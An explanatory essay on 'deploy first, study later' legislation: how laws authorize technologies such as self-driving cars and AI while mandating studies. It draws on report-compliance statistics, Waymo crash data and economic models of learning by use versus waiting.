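# Deploy first, study later: how legislatures have authorized risky technologies while commissioning studies of them

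## What it means to authorize first and study afterwards

Legislatures sometimes let people use a new technology before anyone knows how safe it is, and in the same law order a government department or an outside body to study its effects and report back by a set date. Legislators can then tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. The US Congress did this in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which authorized synthetic fuel projects and told the White House science office and the National Academy of Sciences to study how those projects and other fossil fuel use would change the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. GAO (1981), the audit office of Congress, cited that study in a review of the reports Congress orders. The Florida Legislature did something similar for self-driving cars in *CS/HB 1207* (2012). Anyone with a valid driver's license could operate one from July 2012,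 and the state's motor vehicle department had to report to the legislature on further safety rules by February 2014.

### Terms, and the four possible orders

An authorization is a legal act that lets people use a technology outside the laboratory, whether to test it among the public or to sell it. A mandated study is a report, trial or evaluation that a law, or an approval under that law, requires by a stated date.

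Mandated studies differ in legal force. A study is binding if its result, or its absence, changes what people may legally do, without a new vote. An advisory study changes nothing unless a legislature or agency later acts on it. A law's default rule determines what happens to the permission if the study is late, inconclusive or ignored. A sunset clause, for example, ends the permission on a set date unless legislators renew it. Without such a provision, the permission continues.

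*Congressionally Mandated Reports* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) gives an example of Congress using funding to enforce a reporting requirement. Congress barred the Army from spending more than half of its 2018 money for upgrading the M113, an armored vehicle, until the Army delivered a report on its upgrade strategy. This gave the Army a reason to finish the report, but the condition did not cover quality, so a superficial report could also have released the money.

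A legislature can put permission and evidence in four different orders. They come apart most clearly when a study never arrives.

| Order | Legal use during the study | If the study never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Study, then authorize | None, if use needs permission | The technology stays off the market |
| Authorize, then study | Everything the permission covers | Use continues, unless a default rule ends it |
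| Authorize in stages that depend on evidence | Use up to the current limit | Use stays at the current limit |
| Authorize with no study | Everything the permission covers | Nothing changes |

Studying a technology first holds it back only where people need permission to use it. In 2012, Florida's legislators found that the state neither prohibited nor specifically regulated self-driving cars. The Florida Senate's *SB 1768* (2012) ordered a report and granted no permission, so it would have left the cars as legal as they were before.

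The four orders also differ in the kind of evidence they rely on. Evidence about a technology's effects can come from using it or scaling it up, which is learning by doing, or from the passage of time without wider use, which is learning by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) explains that scaling up may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can then withdraw, while waiting delays any benefits. One kind of learning cannot fully replace the other, because some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the product at first. Authorizing in stages combines the two, and Koh and Sanguanmoo model it as a cap on scale that moves as evidence comes in.

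A legislature that authorizes a technology before studying it relies mainly on learning from its use. But legislators learn little from that use unless someone records the crashes, side effects and complaints. The study clause determines who collects these records and who has to read the results.

### The six parts of a study clause

According to the Congressional Research Service, most reporting clauses in US federal law specify the report's contents, the official responsible, the recipient, the deadline and whether the report is due once or repeatedly. That list omits several things that a study's value depends on. A fuller list has six parts: who writes the study, what question it must answer, when it is due, how it is funded, what power its authors have to obtain data, and what follows from the result. Florida's clause named an author, a question and a deadline, but it provided no money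 or power to demand data and attached no consequence to the result.

The body with the most to lose from a bad result often writes the study. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, compared how five jurisdictions review their regulations and found that the department that introduced a policy generally also reviews it. They list fear of exposing past failures among the reasons reviews go undone. Having an outside body write the study solves only part of this problem. GAO is independent of the departments it audits, but it sends them its drafts for comment, and GAO (2025) found that slow comments from the Defense Department delayed some of its reports to Congress. The department's average response time grew by about 23% between December 2022 and November 2024.

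When a law commissions a study in vague terms, a vague report can satisfy it. As first filed, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1207* (2012) had a study clause that covered rules of the road, safety requirements and a duty on manufacturers to certify that their technology met those requirements. A staff analysis for the Florida Legislature described a report that had to contain proposed rules. The enacted clause required only recommendations on further action "that may be required", and the department could have complied by recommending nothing. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, found similar vagueness in EU laws. They called for a "review", a "review of all elements" or a "report on the implementation and impact", with no agreed definition of any of these terms, and it was often unclear what the European Commission had to examine.

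A deadline for a study can be too vague or too early. Some of the federal clauses that GAO examined in 1981 required reports "from time to time" or "whenever appropriate", which makes it almost impossible to show that a report is late. When the deadline is very early, evaluators have little to measure. Gibson and Kenche argue that a premature evaluation may be worse than none, since it uses up resources and forestalls a better-informed one later. European Commission guidance calls for at least three full years of data before an evaluation, while Florida's department had about nineteen months from the day the law took effect.

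A study's budget limits the methods it can use. Florida's legislative staff expected the original bill to have an "insignificant fiscal impact", which implies that existing employees would write the report at their desks. That seems to be the usual scale. Federal agencies told GAO that some 4,000 reports to Congress cost them a little over $80 million in fiscal year 1980, or about $20,000 each. These are the agencies' own unverified estimates, but an amount of that size pays for a summary of existing records, not a field trial.

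Reviewers who have no right to data depend on what others choose to give them. The European Court of Auditors checked 102 EU laws and found that 29 did not require member states to supply monitoring data. Two-thirds of the 80 completed reviews in its sample reported limits in their data, and missing or incomplete data was among the main problems. A private company that runs the technology may hold most of the useful records.

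The remaining part is the consequence. Without one the study is advisory, however well its authors carry it out.

### How a study can limit deployment

A mandated study can limit the deployment of a technology in three ways. First, if it finds a danger, a legislature or an agency can restrict use, or the law can restrict it automatically. Second, the law can withhold the next stage of permission until the report arrives, so that a late report delays further deployment. Third, the law can end a permission by default if the study is missing or inconclusive, or if legislators don't renew the permission in time. The test for any law that authorizes first is whether deployment was limited in at least one of these ways.

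Restrictions that follow an accident should be considered separately from those that result from a study. Regulators often restrict a technology after a death or a scandal, sometimes while a study happens to be under way. Unless the authorities relied on the study, or the law tied the restriction to it, the death or scandal was the cause.

A European Commission review identified a central weakness in the official car emissions test, but the finding had no effect on the next proposed regulation. The review acknowledged in November 2013 that the test might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could emit more than the legal limit. Two months later the Commission published an impact assessment for a proposed regulation on vehicle emissions, which did not take the problem into account, according to the European Court of Auditors. The "Dieselgate" scandal, over cars that Volkswagen had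 rigged to pass emissions tests, broke in September 2015. Restrictions that came only after that would count as a response to the scandal. At most, an earlier study helps regulators act faster or more precisely after an accident.

### Why legislators choose this order

One reason to authorize a technology while commissioning a study of it is compromise. The Congressional Research Service observes that when members of Congress disagree about granting the executive some power, granting it on condition of a report can serve as a "middle ground". Legislators can make the same bargain over a technology, giving supporters permission and doubters a study. If the study is advisory, the bargain favors supporters, because the permission takes effect at once and the study changes the law only if a later legislature acts. Florida's bill passed by 40 votes to 0 and 112 to 0, according to the Florida Senate.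 Those unanimous votes could reflect a successful compromise or a lack of doubts to begin with.

Legislators may also fear that companies will go elsewhere, though the evidence for this motive is thinner. Florida's lawmakers declared an intent to encourage the development and testing of self-driving cars on the state's roads. Manufacturers could test there from July 2012 if they carried $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. A law-firm article, *An attempt to control what controls itself*, claims that Florida could not establish itself as a testing ground for federal grants or private investment until the 2014 report was submitted, but the statute imposed no such wait. If the report delayed investment, it was because funders were cautious.

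The third motive is real uncertainty. Congress tends to order studies on matters that "may not be well or fully understood", in the words of the Congressional Research Service, and some scholars think learning should be the main purpose of a new law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that Europe's AI law should serve at first as a framework for finding out which technical and regulatory measures work. The wording of a study clause is some evidence of how much its sponsors wanted to learn. Legislators who badly need an answer have reason to fund the study and secure the data for it. A clause that does neither looks more like a concession, though legislators in a hurry may also leave out both.

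### How often mandated reports arrive, and what follows

The available figures cover mandated reports of every kind, most of them unrelated to risky technology. The rough base rate they provide is poor.

Of 1,132 reports that agencies owed Congress in fiscal year 1979, GAO found that more than three-quarters were over 30 days late and half were over 180 days late. Nobody had a complete list of what was due, so nobody could systematically chase missing reports. The Congressional Research Service identified 3,359 new reporting requirements from the Congress of 2017 and 2018 alone, and in 2020 it still knew of no complete list. A later GAO review found that the responsible Pentagon office often took several months just to identify a required report and assign it to someone. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to submit their mandated reports for online publication, and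 the public collection opened in late 2023, according to the Library of Congress (2024). Such a collection makes finished reports easier to find but doesn't show which reports agencies never submitted.

California's record looks worse. State agencies owed the legislature 867 reports between January 1 and December 9, 2024. The news organization CalMatters (2024) found that 84% were not on file with the office that must receive them. Of the 138 on file, 68 were late, so agencies filed about 8% of the reports properly and on time. These figures somewhat understate how many reports were finished, because some agencies completed reports but filed them incorrectly.

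European governments do slightly better in places. British departments must generally review a regulation within five years of its start, and Gibson and Kenche put the share of reviews completed on time at under 40%. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of these reviews, repeated a matching figure from 2021 (RPC, 2025). The backlog fell from over 80 overdue reviews in April 2025 to 47 that December, and was still 47 when the committee published *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026). At EU level, the European Court of Auditors found 69 of 85 reviews late, with an average delay of just over a year across its sample, and the Commission rarely told legislators why.

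Many of these British and EU reviews examine restrictions, which stay in place if the review is late. When a legislature has authorized a technology before studying it, a late report leaves the permission in force, and the technology may spread further each month the report is overdue.

Reports delivered on time can also go unused. The RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes "many cases" in which a review gave good evidence for changing a regulation and no action followed, though it gives no count. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 Commission reviews and the Council, which represents the member governments, to 27. The auditors add that both bodies may use a review later or in other settings, so these numbers may understate use. CBS News found that California lawmakers enacted one in four of the state auditor's recommendations to them.

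State agencies in California, by contrast, implement more than 80% of the auditor's recommendations. CBS News attributes the difference to a law that requires agencies, but not the legislature, to act or explain publicly why they have not. Part of the gap probably exists because an agency can often change its own practice without winning a vote. In Australia, the government publishes a list of the reviews that ministers owe and sends reminders backed by the prime minister's authority, and departments complete close to 100% of the reviews, according to Gibson and Kenche. Australia also demands fewer reviews, mainly of regulations with a substantial or widespread economic effect.

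A legal duty to conduct a study seems to make it more likely that one exists. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle*, found that the European Commission evaluated its own laws patchily, and mainly where legislation required it to. It is harder to pass laws that enforce the duty. A California bill would have required every state agency to list its overdue reports once a year, with a status summary for each, but it failed in February 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 733*, 2025).

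## The case for deploying first

People who want to deploy a technology first treat limited knowledge as a reason to begin. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some harms and benefits appear only when ordinary people use a technology.
2. Delay has victims too, because people go on suffering from problems that the technology would have reduced.
3. Early harms are small, since few people use the technology at first, and companies or regulators can correct them.
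4. A society that knows little about a technology should therefore start using it, watch the results and fix mistakes as they appear.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known general defense of this position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer holds that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the precautionary principle, under which innovators have to show that a product is safe before they release it. Thierer argues that policymakers who plan around the worst case prevent the best outcomes from happening. His main example is the commercial internet, which American companies built in the 1990s without asking an agency to approve each new service. He would rely mostly on lawsuits, existing consumer law, public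 education and competition to deal with harms that do occur.

Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Much of the disagreement over a particular technology is about whether the exception applies. The internet is a favorable example for his argument, since early websites rarely threatened anyone's life. His default doesn't require any study, although harm can be corrected afterwards only if somebody notices it.

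### Why test drives cannot settle the question in advance

Kalra and Paddock put numbers on the claim that some evidence comes only from wide use in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

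Suppose a fleet causes F deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need a distance so long that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that distance is about 3/F:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

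A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

That figure assumes nobody dies. A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles by the same method. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same test based on reported injuries would need only 161 million miles.

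No company can drive that far before it starts selling rides, but that doesn't mean companies should deploy freely. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other test methods, pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence arrives. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher adds that mileage is never the only evidence, because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. The researcher suggests asking how much confidence the driving adds to what developers already had. A regulator can therefore still demand other evidence of safety before deployment.

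The other half of the argument is that delay does harm. Road crashes killed roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in the statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record. The robotaxi company Waymo cites a later RAND model in which deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That model starts with cars that are already somewhat safer, but test drives cannot establish beforehand that cars will cause fewer deaths.

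### What driverless mileage has shown since

Companies did deploy driverless cars, and the evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US auto insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the written account of each reported crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo.

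| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
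| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability insurance claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

The three methods have different weaknesses, but their results point in the same direction. The claims study found reductions of 86% and 90% even against recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, which addresses the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones. More driving has also allowed more detailed comparisons. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a Waymo study of 7.1 million miles could compare overall crash rates, and its successor, at 56.7 million miles, could separate eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

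The direction of the benefit is more certain than its size, which depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS study uses police records for the whole urban area, with no such allowance. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of even the lower benchmark. In the IIHS study, the reduction in crashes of all kinds ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes that counted.

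The results have other limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the IIHS team counted were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and Waymo notes that none of its current cities has much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for new locations or other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but no one can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

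The evidence on deaths remains weak. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million, but that threshold applies only to miles without a death. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. The threshold also depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, and at 1.4 the required distance falls to 214 million. Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in September 2026, but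 the data supported that description better for injuries than for deaths.

### When learning from use justifies faster adoption

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models when a government should speed up AI adoption to learn about its harms. A planner who acts for society as a whole chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (full adoption). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability µ, and values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

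The central assumption is about discovery. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption. Nobody learns anything without use, and full use reveals the harm for certain. Suppose also that the planner can withdraw AI afterwards. Full adoption at the start is then worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, which society collects only if AI proves safe, because the planner withdraws it otherwise. The total is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, but its own payoff equation gives a plus.)

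Suppose, for example, that the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and δ is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%, but one who learns from use should adopt it if the chance is up to about 39%. Between those figures, society accepts an expected loss in the first period in exchange for information.

Gans contrasts this with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which society learns only by waiting, so the planner has a reason to hold back if adoption is hard to reverse. Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and thinks it suits drugs, buildings and other physical products but works less well where harm depends on how people respond. A short trial of AI in schools might find that students lose motivation but end before the gains from personal tutoring appear, and a social media algorithm might look harmless until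 millions of people use it.

Even optimistic planners adopt AI more slowly when adoption is permanent. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% would choose full adoption if AI could be withdrawn, but about 69% adoption if it could not. A planner who puts the chance at 27%, and who would reject AI if there were nothing to learn, would still start with about 45% adoption. So the model can support a limited start even when it cannot be undone.

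The result depends heavily on the assumption that full adoption exposes every harm within one period. If full adoption exposed a harm only half the time, the 39% threshold in the example would fall to about 30%. Harms that develop slowly or that nobody records therefore weaken the case for deploying first.

Limited trials could provide some of the same information with fewer people exposed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and running a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In the paper's model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks.

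### The AI laboratories' case for releasing models in steps

AI companies have made their own version of the argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it gives everybody more time to adjust. If companies release a series of increasingly capable models, people can experience the benefits and problems for themselves, and governments have time to write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. Companies also learn how people misuse their products, which OpenAI says laboratory testing cannot fully predict.

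OpenAI had tried a cautious form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, then released the full model in November after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. This resembles authorization in stages, except that the company set the stages itself and no law required it to stop if the evidence showed harm.

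Small steps in capability can still produce very large steps in use. Gans notes that ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. Schools and employers had little time to adapt. Releases can also push competitors to move faster, which shortens the time between steps. Altman acknowledged in his essay that the balance could shift against continued deployment, and he included an unsafe race among his examples of the dangers.

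The laboratories also argue for going slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all endorsed some form of buying time to develop protections. A company can believe both that early release gives society experience and that slower scaling gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but then it needs some rule for deciding when to hold a model back.

### Who bears the early harm, and who can still refuse

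Early harms may be small in total, but the total doesn't show who suffers them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. More recently, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. None of the three was a customer or had agreed to take part in an experiment.

Supporters can answer that human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. That is a good answer if the cars are safer from the start, but the first pedestrians meet the least proven cars. Compensation would help more. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during pilot studies. In a model of competing technologies, Gans finds that liability for harm often works better than restrictions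 in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for a cap on scale because companies that do not pay for the harm they cause have reason to expand faster than society would want.

Correction also requires still being able to stop the deployment. Uber and Cruise shut down their driverless programs after those crashes, when few people depended on the cars. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and withdrawing a service of that size would affect many more riders and workers. Gans argues that technical designs can also become hard to change, because by the time harm emerges, developers may have put so much into one approach that switching to a safer one is impractical. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safer and more efficient designs.

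Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, opposes a pause on AI development but does not recommend releasing everything at once. He asks for more small-scale experiments, run early enough that people can still limit any damage.

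## The case for studying first, and for permission that depends on evidence

Deploying first works only if people can still correct a mistake after they discover it. Two other positions start from doubt that they can. Supporters of studying first want evidence before a legislature authorizes a technology. Supporters of staged permission would allow early use but require evidence to move to the next stage or to keep the permission.

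### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

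Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. By the time the harms were clear, change was difficult, because mature technologies depend on one another and altering one means altering many.

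Collingridge thought that nobody could reliably predict the social effects of a new technology, however hard they studied it, so he did not take this as an argument for thorough study before authorization. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the features that he thought made correction expensive: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied this list to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. By the same standard, a company can withdraw a fleet of robotaxis more easily than a country can replace its power stations.

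Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some prediction. People who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 had no reason or means to monitor it. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990, forecasters could say much more about the effects of electric cars than anyone could have said about cars in 1908. If Croy is right, a study before authorization can be useful without forecasting everything, because it can identify which harms to monitor and which would be irreversible.

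### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness and found that waiting has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value exists when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before acting.

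Suppose a technology could be used in each of two periods. With probability 0.8 it is safe and brings a gain of 10 in each period of use. With probability 0.2 it is unsafe and causes a loss of 30 in each period of use. Using it for one period without knowing whether it is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If people know by the second period whether it is safe, and can act on that knowledge, they use it only if it is safe, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

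| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, learn from use, and stop if unsafe | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait for a study that gives the right answer | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deploy when nobody can stop | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deploying first is better than waiting for the study if people can later stop the deployment. If they can't, the value of deploying first falls from 10 to 4, which is half the value of waiting.

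The value can fall from 10 to 4 even if nothing physically prevents stopping. Suppose a legislature authorizes the technology and commissions a study, which correctly finds that the technology is unsafe, but nobody acts on the finding. Use continues, and the second period is worth 2 on average instead of 8, just as it would be if the deployment were irreversible.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the mistake that Arrow and Fisher wanted to prevent. Decision-makers often replace an uncertain outcome with its average and forget that they could learn more by waiting. In the example, they would deploy because they would value irreversible deployment at 4 and waiting at only 2. They should instead compare 4 with 8, the value of waiting when they might get an answer. The quasi-option value is the amount that the prospect of an answer adds to the value of waiting, which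 is 8 − 2 = 6.

Waiting isn't always better, even when a decision is permanent. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. If the loss in the example were 10 instead of 30, an irreversible deployment would be worth 12, compared with 8 for waiting. The 1974 result is also limited because Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits proportional to the scale of development. Many later studies suggested that the case for holding back often fails when people can choose any scale and benefits are not proportional to it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* partly disputes this, arguing that the case holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

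### How reliable correction has to be

The example also shows how confident a legislature must be in later correction to justify deploying first. Let s be the chance that, if the technology is unsafe, people find out during the first period and stop it. Deploying first is then worth 4 + 6s, which exceeds the 8 from waiting for a perfect study only if s is above two-thirds.

That is harder than it sounds, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the study arrives on time, an 80% chance that it then detects the harm, and an 80% chance that the authorities then act. The chance that all three happen is about 51%, and deploying first is worth about 7.1.

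But a study done before deployment can fail too. If it had the same 51% chance of preventing the use of an unsafe technology, and legislators otherwise authorized the technology, waiting would be worth only about 5.1. Whenever both routes are equally reliable, deploying first is worth 2 more than waiting, which is the average gain from the first period. The case for studying first therefore needs another reason. Authorities may find it easier to refuse a permission than to withdraw one, or the possible loss may be larger. If the loss were above 40 per period, the first period of use would have a negative expected value, and waiting for a perfect study would be better even if people were certain to be able to stop later.

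All of this assumes that a study can find the harm without deployment. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only development produces the information. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where companies drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. But they think environmental harms can usually be studied independently. For example, biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. If they are right, scientists can investigate many of a technology's harms before it is used, though discovering its benefits may often require using it.

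Where learning does depend on use, it matters how much use is needed. Suppose that legislators may deploy the technology to a share x of its eventual users in the first period, and that nobody can withdraw it from those users. If any use at all reveals the harm, an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann attribute to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, the total value is 8 − 4x, so the best policy is the smallest possible trial. If the chance of discovery equals the share of users, as in Gans's model, the value is 2 + 8x − 6x². The best share is then two-thirds, which is worth only about 4.7. The same uncertainty about safety can justify either a tiny trial or a large one, depending on how quickly use reveals harm.

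### Adoption over decades

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the logic of waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, which would cause damage in every sector then using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one is reassuring, and the probability μ that one is still to come falls according to

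dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. The equation contains no term for the level of adoption, so wider use teaches society nothing extra.

In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it. By the equation above, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

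Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so rapid improvement makes a disaster worse. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the new technology, faster improvement justifies more adoption.

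Another reason for the long delays is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which improves by 2% a year, so there is little to gain from taking any risk at first. With these numbers, the formula for the best policy implies that no sector should adopt the technology for about 18 years in the slower case and about nine in the faster one. A technology that was much better from the start would justify earlier use. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism but are a poor guide to how long to delay any real technology.

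In the model, companies that bear only part of the damage they cause adopt too early, and sectors sometimes adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms while harming democracy. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often refers to a supervised trial with real customers. They prove that when companies bear less than the full damage, some version of the policy is always better than no regulation.

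Acemoglu and Lensman's most questionable assumption is that people learn nothing about a technology by using it. They defend it by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early adoption might produce useful knowledge and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. Their model and Gans's describe opposite extremes, and most technologies probably fall between them, which is a reason to consider granting permission in stages.

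### Permission that expires or grows

A sunset clause is the simplest way to make permission depend on a later decision. Its benefit depends on how legislators treat the renewal.

Suppose the permission in the two-period example expires after the first period. If legislators learn whether the technology is safe and renew only if it is, the law is worth 10. If they always renew, it is worth 4, the same as a permission without a sunset. If they cannot agree and the permission lapses, it is worth 2, because society loses a technology that was probably safe. A sunset clause therefore helps only if somebody produces evidence in time and legislators use it.

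The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás discusses sunset clauses alongside experimental legislation, in which a law applies for a limited time, and often to a limited place or group, so that legislators can evaluate the results. If a technology is legal in only one district, for example, evaluators can check whether accidents there change relative to similar districts. Agencies can use the same approach in their own rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) recommends that in some cases they design rules that are easy to test and readjust.

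McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programs that already worked this way. They defined planned adaptation as committing in advance to re-evaluate a policy and systematically trying to gather new facts for the re-evaluation. Of the 32 federal initiatives they examined, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others gathered evidence but didn't change their rules. The national highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

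The US program for setting air quality standards came closest to the ideal. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each standard every five years. For particle pollution, Congress also gave the agency more research money than it had requested, which scientists used for a ten-year program aimed at the coming reviews. The reviews changed the standards. The EPA first regulated visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometers, and then those smaller than 2.5 micrometers, as studies linked the smaller particles more strongly to disease. But McCray and colleagues report that the agency often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

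The EPA's program adjusts restrictions. Two of the other four programs that qualified, aircraft certification and the monitoring of drugs already on sale, deal with permission. Conditional drug approval goes further by letting a company sell a treatment while it completes the trials meant to confirm its benefit.

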